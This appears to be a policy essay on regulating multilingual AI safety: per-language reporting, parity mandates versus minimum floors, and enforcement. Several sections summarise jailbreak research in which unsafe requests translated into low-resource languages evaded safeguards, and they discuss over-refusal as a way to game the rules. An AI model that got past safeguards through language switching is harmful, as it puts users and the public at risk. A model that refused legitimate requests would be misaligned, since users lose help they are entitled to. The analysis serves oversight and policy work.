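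Other platforms have made large cuts too. Social Media Today reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 for the first half of 2026, and that Meta's number fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two reports in 2026. Publishing the figures may have prevented even larger cuts, but nobody can check because no similar group of platforms kept its figures secret.

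Having fewer moderators doesn't necessarily mean worse protection if the software has improved. TikTok's accuracy figures don't show whether it has. The company reported 99.1% accuracy for late 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and 91.8% for late 2025 in the new template. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have changed how it measures accuracy.

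A bad audit doesn't guarantee a change either. The DSA requires yearly outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The company still refused to add age checks across its site.

Audits at least give outsiders some reason to trust the figures. Critics have long dismissed platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency means little unless someone independent can verify it. The European Commission is still working on the basics, and participants at a December 2026 meeting with platforms discussed inconsistencies and data quality, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

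### A safety report for each language

Developers already report some results by language in their system cards, but each decides what to include. Peppin and colleagues recommend that developers report which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each. A list of supported languages isn't enough on its own. Mistral, for example, claimed to support only a handful, but speakers of many other languages relied on its models.

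A standard report could have one column for each language. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | English | Hindi | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of requests | Written in English | Half native-authored, half human translation | Human translation | Machine translation |
| Harmful requests | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 150 |
| Grader | Automated judge, plus two people for 300 answers | Automated judge, plus two people for 300 answers | Automated judge, plus two people for 300 answers | Automated judge only |
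| Human agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | Not measured |
| Unsafe-response rate (95% interval) | 2.0% (1.4% to 2.9%) | 2.6% (1.9% to 3.6%) | 4.0% (3.1% to 5.2%) | 2.0% (0.7% to 5.7%) |
| Incoherent, off-topic or wrong-language answers | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 22.0% |
| Over-refusal rate | 2.0% of 600 | 3.5% of 600 | 6.5% of 600 | 9.0% of 100 |
| Known gaps | No long conversations | Little Hindi in Latin letters | No native-authored requests about self-harm | No requests about self-harm |

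The similar unsafe-response rates in Hausa and English don't establish that the model is equally safe in both languages. The true Hausa rate could plausibly be as high as 5.7%, and no Hausa speaker graded the answers. Of the 147 Hausa answers that didn't count as unsafe, 33 were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. The Swahili result is worse but much more reliable. The reported results put the unsafe-response rate roughly 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points higher in Swahili than in English.

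The report should also give the model's version, the date of the test and whether the product's usual filters and instructions were in place. Fable 5.1's unsafe-response rate was more than ten times as high through the API as on Anthropic's chat site, so a table without these details could mislead readers badly.

Some problems with the DSA reports have simple solutions. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each file against the template before publication. This would have caught TikTok's use of "ie", the country code for Ireland, instead of "ga", the code for the Irish language. The software could also reject empty columns, so that a developer that hadn't tested Hausa would have to write "not tested". Otherwise, the company that discloses the least can look the best. Facebook has to explain its figure of 24.7% for Maltese, while Pinterest published no accuracy figures by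 language.

Developers should keep old versions of their reports available so that readers can see what changed. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, replaced its February 2026 report in April but kept the original on the same page, as its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) shows.

### Thin tests and selective benchmarks

A company can mislead readers with a true statement about its language coverage. In 2024 TikTok claimed to have moderators for "at least one official language" of every EU country, but Kroet (2024) reported that it had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Both statements can be true because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland.

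The claim "Tested in 40 languages" could be just as misleading. Suppose a developer sends 20 harmful requests in each of 40 languages, and the model's true rate of unsafe responses is 10% in every language. By chance, about five languages will show no unsafe responses. A developer should count a language as tested only if it sent a minimum number of requests in that language, and should report the size of its smallest test next to the number of languages tested.

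Developers can also choose the benchmarks that make them look best. This problem is greater in languages with several benchmarks. Developers have little choice in many languages, and *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that some languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark.

Suppose a model's true unsafe-response rate is 3% in English and 5% in Korean, and the developer runs five separate tests with 300 requests in each language. Each test has about a 13% chance of making Korean look at least as safe as English. There is about a 50% chance that at least one of the five will do so, and the developer could publish that one and withhold the rest. Regulators could prevent this by naming a core set of tests that every developer must use. Developers that wanted to report other tests would have to register them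 in advance and publish all the results.

Even complete results are more convincing if others can repeat the tests. Bhatia and colleagues call for regular publication of detailed data and for evaluations independent of the developers. They also want companies to tell the communities that helped with testing what improvements resulted.

### What attackers could learn

A table of results by language also shows attackers where safeguards are weakest. For everyday harms, this risk is small compared with the benefit to users, because anyone can try a request in several languages and researchers already publish similar comparisons. A Swahili-speaking parent or teacher, for example, has good reason to want to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers about self-harm in Swahili.

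Publishing results by language is riskier when the tests cover weapons or cyberattacks. A developer may have tested its filters in 100 languages. Without the results, an attacker would have to try those languages one by one to find where the filters are weak, and might get caught. The published results would save the attacker most of that work.

The best answer is to give the full results to a regulator and a summary to the public. The regulator would see results for every language and type of harm, and could inspect the requests, answers and grades in confidence. The public version would keep the full table for accuracy, over-refusal and everyday harms. For weapons and cyberattacks, it would give only the number of languages, the sample sizes and the methods until the developer had fixed any serious weakness. Leaving out the language's name wouldn't be enough, because attackers who read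 that a filter fails 30% of the time in one of 50 languages would know that language was worth finding.

The DSA has a similar arrangement for risk assessments and audits. Under Article 42, a platform can remove details from the public version if publishing them might, for example, create significant security vulnerabilities. It must then send the complete reports to the authorities and explain what it removed.

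Developers would be tempted to withhold embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. A wrong answer in Hmong about medicines would not help someone plan an attack, so a rule should list the kinds of results that developers may withhold and set a date for reviewing each decision to withhold. The regulator should also check the public summary against the full results and publish its conclusion, because nobody else outside the company could check the withheld figures.

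## Parity mandate, minimum floor or disclosure

Publishing a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to improve it. Platforms have reported their moderation figures by language under the Digital Services Act since 2023, with little sign that moderation has improved. People who want safer models in Swahili or Maltese may therefore want a rule that requires a particular result, either a parity mandate or a minimum floor. Most of the arguments for a parity mandate support a floor at least as well.

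### Fairness and small markets

The simplest argument for parity is fairness. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards. Those users did nothing to deserve weaker protection, and most wouldn't know they had it.

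A comparison with English also shows what a developer can achieve. If a model's unsafe-response rate is 0.5% in English, the developer will struggle to argue that 5% in Greek is the best anyone can do. A parity requirement becomes stricter as the model improves in English, but a fixed floor doesn't. If a regulator set a floor of 5% and left it there, a developer could have a rate of 0.1% in English and 4.9% in Greek a few years later and still comply. The regulator could revise the floor every year in line with what the best developers achieve, but regulators are often slow. Parity adjusts without a revision, which is probably the best reason to prefer it to a floor.

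A system can meet a parity mandate and still perform badly in every language. *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* (Olofsson, 2025) describes an investigation by the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove before Kenya's 2022 elections, which found that Facebook approved adverts containing explicit hate speech in both English and Swahili. Olofsson uses the case to show how safety breaks down in poorly supported languages, but Facebook failed in English too, so it might have passed a parity test without protecting Kenyan voters in either language.

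A second argument is that companies have little commercial reason to serve small languages. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) sorts the EU's official languages by how much web text they have. The low-resource ones are the mother tongue of 2.2 million people in the EU, about 0.5% of the speakers counted. A developer with 10 million EU customers might have 52,000 who speak one of these languages. Paying people to translate 20,000 safety examples into one of them would cost about $1.05 million, or $20 per customer even if all 52,000 spoke that language.

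A binding rule changes this calculation because the developer would risk losing the right to sell to all 10 million. A floor and a parity mandate create the same pressure, so the argument supports requiring a particular result but doesn't favour either rule.

Governments could also pay for the work directly. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* recommends that they offer grants and incentives to support local people working on language technology, and that universities build the evaluation datasets. Kanepajs and colleagues point out that open datasets are public goods, which every developer can use, so no single developer has much reason to pay for them. Some of this work may be fairly cheap. They cite a study in which 900 prompts, half of which required local knowledge, cut the success rate of jailbreaks by more than half.

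### Attackers can choose the language

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, and the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts. Models have improved since, but an attacker can still pick whichever language works best, so even people who care only about English speakers have a security reason to want better safeguards in languages such as Swahili.

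However, this is an argument for limiting the unsafe-response rate in the worst language, which isn't the same as equality:

highest rate in any language ≤ limit

Suppose Model A has an unsafe-response rate of 12% in every language, while Model B's rate is 1% in English and 3% in Swahili. Model A passes a strict parity test, but Model B fails it and would also nearly always fail a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. Yet Model B is safer in both languages, and an attacker who uses whichever language works better succeeds 3% of the time instead of 12%. The developer could bring Model B into parity by letting its English rate rise to 3%, but that would not stop attackers who use Swahili, and it would help those who use English.

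Real models show the same problem. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored models' answers to harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. The benchmark gives an English average and an average for all four languages, from which one can work out the approximate average for the other three:

| Model | English | Other three languages | Gap |
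|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

If a rule allowed a gap of 0.05, Mistral Large would pass and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fail. But Gemini's score in the other three languages is more than twice Mistral's score in English. Machines translated the prompts and graded the answers, which makes the small gaps uncertain but could hardly explain the difference between these two models.

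GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in every language because moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The blocking may be excellent protection, but the test contains only harmful prompts, so it can't show how many harmless ones the software would block.

A limit on the worst language doesn't fully solve the security problem either, because an attacker can try several languages. Suppose 3% of requests get through in each of ten languages. If the same requests get through in every language, trying all ten gains the attacker nothing. If failures in different languages are independent, a request has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of getting through in at least one. The real figure is probably somewhere between, since Zhang and colleagues found that a request can be much harder to handle safely in one language than in another. For the most dangerous subjects,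 a regulator should therefore also limit the share of requests that get through in at least one tested language.

### Levelling down

Critics of equality rules worry most about levelling down, or reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many standard methods for making algorithms fair do this, and they object when the loss does not help the other group. In cancer screening, for example, software could achieve equal detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve best.

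They instead propose what they call a minimum rate constraint. For example, the software might have to detect at least 90% of cancers in every group, but could do better in some groups than in others. A minimum floor would apply the same rule to languages.

The objection comes from Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991), which considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, a world where everyone is equally badly off is better in one respect than a world where some are better off and others worse off, which most people find hard to accept. Parfit contrasted this with the priority view, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are. On that view, lowering a Swahili rate from 8% to 5% is more valuable than lowering an English rate from 4% to 1%, but raising the English rate has no value.

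Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, replies that egalitarians can resist the objection without giving up their view. An egalitarian can also value things besides equality, and conclude that making a model less safe in English is worse overall even if it is fairer in one respect. A regulator doesn't need to settle this debate, because hardly anyone on either side would want a rule that a developer can satisfy by making its model worse.

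The best reply to the objection is that a developer is unlikely to make its English safeguards worse on purpose, because English speakers are usually its most valuable customers. Improving performance in other languages may also help everyone. Researchers at the AI company Cohere report in *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) that adding languages to one kind of training improved their models' overall performance. They also found that training on harms specific to one culture made models better at avoiding harms recognised everywhere.

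These gains sometimes have drawbacks. Cohere taught its Aya 101 model to refuse harmful requests in 101 languages, which cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78% to 89% but made the model's answers worse in general.

A developer is more likely to level down in the weaker language, by making the model too cautious there. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut that safety filters can learn, which is to treat a message as more dangerous just because it is in a non-Latin script. HaloGuard's developers built their multilingual training data to remove this shortcut. If a rule measured only unsafe responses, another developer would have a reason to leave it in, because blocking more Thai messages of every kind would help the model pass in Thai. Kanepajs and colleagues cite two deliberate fixes with similar effects. One made a model refuse more harmless requests, and the other, telling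 the model to "think in English", may make it less useful for local questions.

Developers could also meet a floor by making a model refuse too much, so either rule needs a limit on over-refusal in each language. A parity rule also needs to disregard a smaller gap if the model has become less safe in any language since the previous version. That would stop developers from narrowing the gap by making the model less safe in its stronger languages, but they could still hold back an improvement in English that would widen it.

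### Withdrawal from small languages

A developer that can't meet the standard in Hausa could block the language, which might not make users safer. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of risky questions in Hausa. If the developer blocks Hausa, half the users might give up and the other half might switch to a small open model that gives harmful answers to 20% of such questions. For every 100 risky questions users originally asked, the number of harmful answers would rise from four to ten, and the users who gave up would also lose the chatbot's good answers.

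It is hard to say how likely developers would be to cut off a language under a mandate. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues knew of no documented case of a developer cutting off a language entirely, though developers had restricted particular features, such as image generation. No law then punished poor results in a small language, so the record is weak evidence of what companies would do under a mandate.

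A parity mandate gives developers more reason to drop a language than a minimum floor does, because a model that meets the floor in Swahili can still violate parity if it is safer in English. Dropping Swahili could then be the cheapest way to comply. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by giving developers time to improve before any penalty and by requiring notice before they remove a widely used language.

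### Whether the tests are ready

Kanepajs and colleagues favour strong EU action on languages, but wrote that it "may be premature" to require a specific score on a specific benchmark, because no authoritative test existed. Their own experiment shows why. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages to five leading models. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted more of the harmful prompts in languages with less web text, while the other three showed no clear pattern. The researchers also checked 19 "harmful" prompts that models had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation.

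An error of that size barely matters when the unsafe-response rate is 3%, but at 20% it would change the result by about two percentage points, which could be the whole margin.

The evidence has improved since 2024, but no results in any language yet clearly support a finding of parity within two points. Supporters of a mandate can reply that good tests won't appear until somebody needs them. A developer has little reason to pay for a Hausa test about self-harm if no rule depends on the result. Regulators also don't need a perfect test to act on an extreme failure, once native speakers have confirmed a sample of the answers.

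Allowing for errors in translation and grading works better with a minimum floor than with a parity mandate. A regulator can set a lenient floor at first and act only when a model clearly fails it. A wide parity margin would be less useful because it would pass a model that was equally dangerous in every language.

### The burden on small developers

A full test costs a large developer less than a cent per user but could cost a small one more than $10 per user. Kanepajs and colleagues would avoid most of this problem by covering only models with systemic risk, at least initially, and by requiring developers to report their results rather than reach a set level of performance. They think such rules are therefore unlikely to impede innovation, but accept that proper cost estimates are still needed.

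Rough tests can be very cheap. Running one on five models in 24 languages, with 24,000 answers in total, cost an estimated $134.54 in model fees. The test relied on Google Translate and an automated judge, so its results could serve as an early warning, but a regulator couldn't base a fine on them.

Exempting small developers has a drawback, since small open models often do worst in low-resource languages. Publicly funded shared tests would be better than a permanent exemption. A small developer could then run the same cheap check as everyone else and pay for native-speaking graders only in languages where the check found a problem.

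### English as the target

Requiring parity with English works only if English speakers get a good result on the right test, and neither condition is safe to assume. English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a developer could match its English results in other languages and still leave everyone poorly protected.

The English test may also measure the wrong things for speakers of other languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its rules from 17 regional regulatory sources, on the grounds that local law and culture define what is safe, and treats Canadian French as a separate setting. Accuracy tests have the same problem. *Translating Safety*, by Peppin and colleagues, reports that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge exam, require knowledge of Western culture, and that 84.9% of its geography questions are only about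 North America or Europe. A model could score as well on a Swahili translation of the exam as on the English version and still know little about Tanzania.

Supporters of parity could use the model's best language as the reference instead of English. English speakers would then benefit too if the model was safer in Bengali. But the best of 24 results is partly luck, so the developer might have to match a standard higher than the model's real performance in any language. A floor needs no reference language, although the regulator would have to set its level separately for each test.

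### Who proposes what

Most published proposals stop short of a parity mandate. The most detailed EU proposal, by Kanepajs and colleagues, would require developers of models with systemic risk to report how capable each model is in the EU's 24 official languages and how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in all languages. The jailbreak requirement can't mean a full test in 7,000 languages, and they acknowledge that the number of possible language mixtures may make complete testing infeasible. They hoped the AI Act's Code of Practice would include such requirements, but its testing rules don't mention languages.

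Supporters of disclosure expect it to lead to stricter rules later, as EU reporting on emissions led to tighter limits on carbon. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in Latvia and Spain, while an unsafe-response rate depends on who wrote and graded the test.

In a 2025 paper for Cohere's research lab, Peppin and colleagues recommend support for multilingual datasets, more transparency about languages, and help with research and computing power, but they don't call for requiring a particular result. Cohere sells language models, so it would benefit from the funding and would have to obey any mandate. This conflict of interest is not a reason to dismiss the advice, which resembles what independent researchers recommend.

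Several civil society groups met at the New Delhi summit. In their account of the meeting, Bhatia and colleagues write that AI systems should work "equally well" across languages, which sounds like parity. They specifically request independent evaluation, published results and a larger role for local experts. They also want companies to stop threatening good-faith researchers with legal action, and they object to schemes that let a company choose its own evaluators. These changes would make disclosure much more credible, because outsiders could check a company's figures without asking its permission.

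Olofsson, a United Nations official writing in a personal capacity, comes closest to proposing a binding standard. Developers would report accuracy and safety for every language they claim to support. Regulators would refuse to approve a model for sensitive uses if it fell below a minimum threshold, and governments would buy only systems shown to work in the languages the public uses. The proposal combines a floor with disclosure, but Olofsson doesn't suggest a number for the threshold. Developers could also avoid reporting on a language by not claiming to support it.

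In a later article, *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, Olofsson (2026) warns that companies can add languages and raise benchmark scores without giving the people who speak those languages any say. The warning also applies to thresholds, since a company that must pass a test will prepare for it. Olofsson wants communities to have real power to decide how others collect and use their language data. If communities also helped to write and replace the test items, it would be harder for developers to train for the test.

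The bottom tier in the Frontier Model Forum's proposal is close to a minimum floor for weapons and cyber risks. The Forum also recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and disagreement between graders rather than as one combined score, but none of this is binding on developers.

Outright opposition to a parity mandate is harder to find than caution about one. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the clearest case against equality as the only goal, and they propose binding minimum standards instead, but they are writing about algorithms in general.

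### Five rules compared

The prompt counts in this table assume true unsafe-response rates of 3%, separate prompts for each language and an 80% chance that the model passes.

| Rule | Protection | Cost | Enforcement | How developers could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parity | None if the model is equally unsafe everywhere | Highest | Impossible to prove, since every test has some error | Hold back English improvements, or drop languages |
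| Parity within a margin | Limits gaps but not the overall level of harm | About 1,140 prompts per language for two points, plus repairs | Feasible only where tests are very good | As above, or use easy prompts that shrink every gap |
| Minimum floor | Limits harm in each covered language | About 810 prompts per language for a 5% limit, plus repairs | Feasible for clear failures | Use easy prompts or a lenient judge, or refuse too much |
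| Duty to test | Depends on what the developer does next | Testing only | Easy to confirm that a test took place | Run small or weak tests |
| Disclosure by language | Depends on buyers, journalists and regulators | Low once results exist | Easy to spot a missing figure, harder to spot a false one | Publish only the best benchmarks |

A floor offers the most direct protection for its cost, but only if the regulator controls the test. A developer that could choose its own prompts and judge might meet a 5% floor without improving anything. Disclosure depends on people who can switch products or embarrass the developer, and speakers of small languages often can't do either.

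### Combining the rules

Lawmakers don't have to choose one rule for every harm. A mixed system could look like this:

| Harm or use | Rule | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Strict floor for the worst language, and a limit on requests that get through in any language | A broad set, with some drawn at random |
| Dangerous answers about self-harm or medicines | Floor where a sound test exists, and disclosure elsewhere | Covered languages |
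| Other everyday harms, over-refusal and accuracy | Duty to test and disclosure | Covered languages |
| Public services that the law already requires to be equal | Floor, plus parity within a margin | The official languages concerned |

Parity belongs in the last row because users of those services, such as French speakers dealing with Canada's federal government, have a legal right to equal treatment. The floor still matters there because chatbots could meet a parity requirement by performing equally badly in both languages.

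In the other rows, a gap could still serve as a warning. If a model's rate was four points higher in Korean than in English, the regulator could require the developer to explain why, even if both rates met the floor. The cause might be a faulty translation or a filter that the developer never tested in Korean.

The duties could become stricter as the tests improve. In Hausa, where no test about self-harm exists, a developer would at first have to report "not tested" while a public institute paid native speakers to write a test. Once two independent teams had run it and got similar results, every developer would have to use it and publish its score. A floor would follow a year or two later, and the regulator could use the published scores to set a realistic level. If most developers already had failure rates below 4%, a floor that allowed up to 5% would be achievable and would mainly affect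 the worst models.

Developers would benefit if the test were never ready, so the law should give the institute a deadline and a budget. The law should also let the regulator lower the floor as models improve. Otherwise the floor will go out of date, and the best argument for parity will apply again.

### What should follow a failure

The right remedy depends on who is in danger. If a model's safeguards against helping with weapons fail in one language, everyone is at risk, so a warning to users is useless. The developer should fix the weakness before release or block the dangerous subject in every language. Blocking only the weak language is a poor substitute, because users can mix languages and software may not recognise which one they are using.

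Delaying the whole product would usually be excessive for everyday harms. Suppose a chatbot falls below the minimum floor on questions about medicines in Hmong but does well on other subjects. The developer could send those questions to a service staffed by people, or show a warning in Hmong while it fixes the problem, with a deadline of perhaps six months. The regulator should then test whether the chatbot refuses reasonable questions as well as whether it gives unsafe answers, because the quickest way to remove unsafe answers would be to stop answering questions about medicines.

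A fine based on revenue from one language can be too small to make a developer fix its model. If a developer earns $500,000 a year from speakers of a language, a fine of 10% of that revenue is $50,000. Properly fixing the model's safety problems in that language might cost $1 million, so the developer would save money by paying the fine every year for almost two decades. Regulators should base the fine on the developer's total revenue or on the cost of the repair it avoided.

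A developer that doesn't test shouldn't be better off than one that tests and finds a problem. The regulator could run the missing test itself and charge the developer for it. A false report should bring a larger penalty than a bad result, because otherwise the honest developer would pay more than the dishonest one.

Open-weight models leave fewer options because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. For the most serious risks, the model has to pass the evaluation before release. For everyday harms, the developer could publish the weakness next to the download, so that a clinic in Kano would know not to rely on the model in Hausa. The developer could offer a corrected version later, though some people would keep using the old one.
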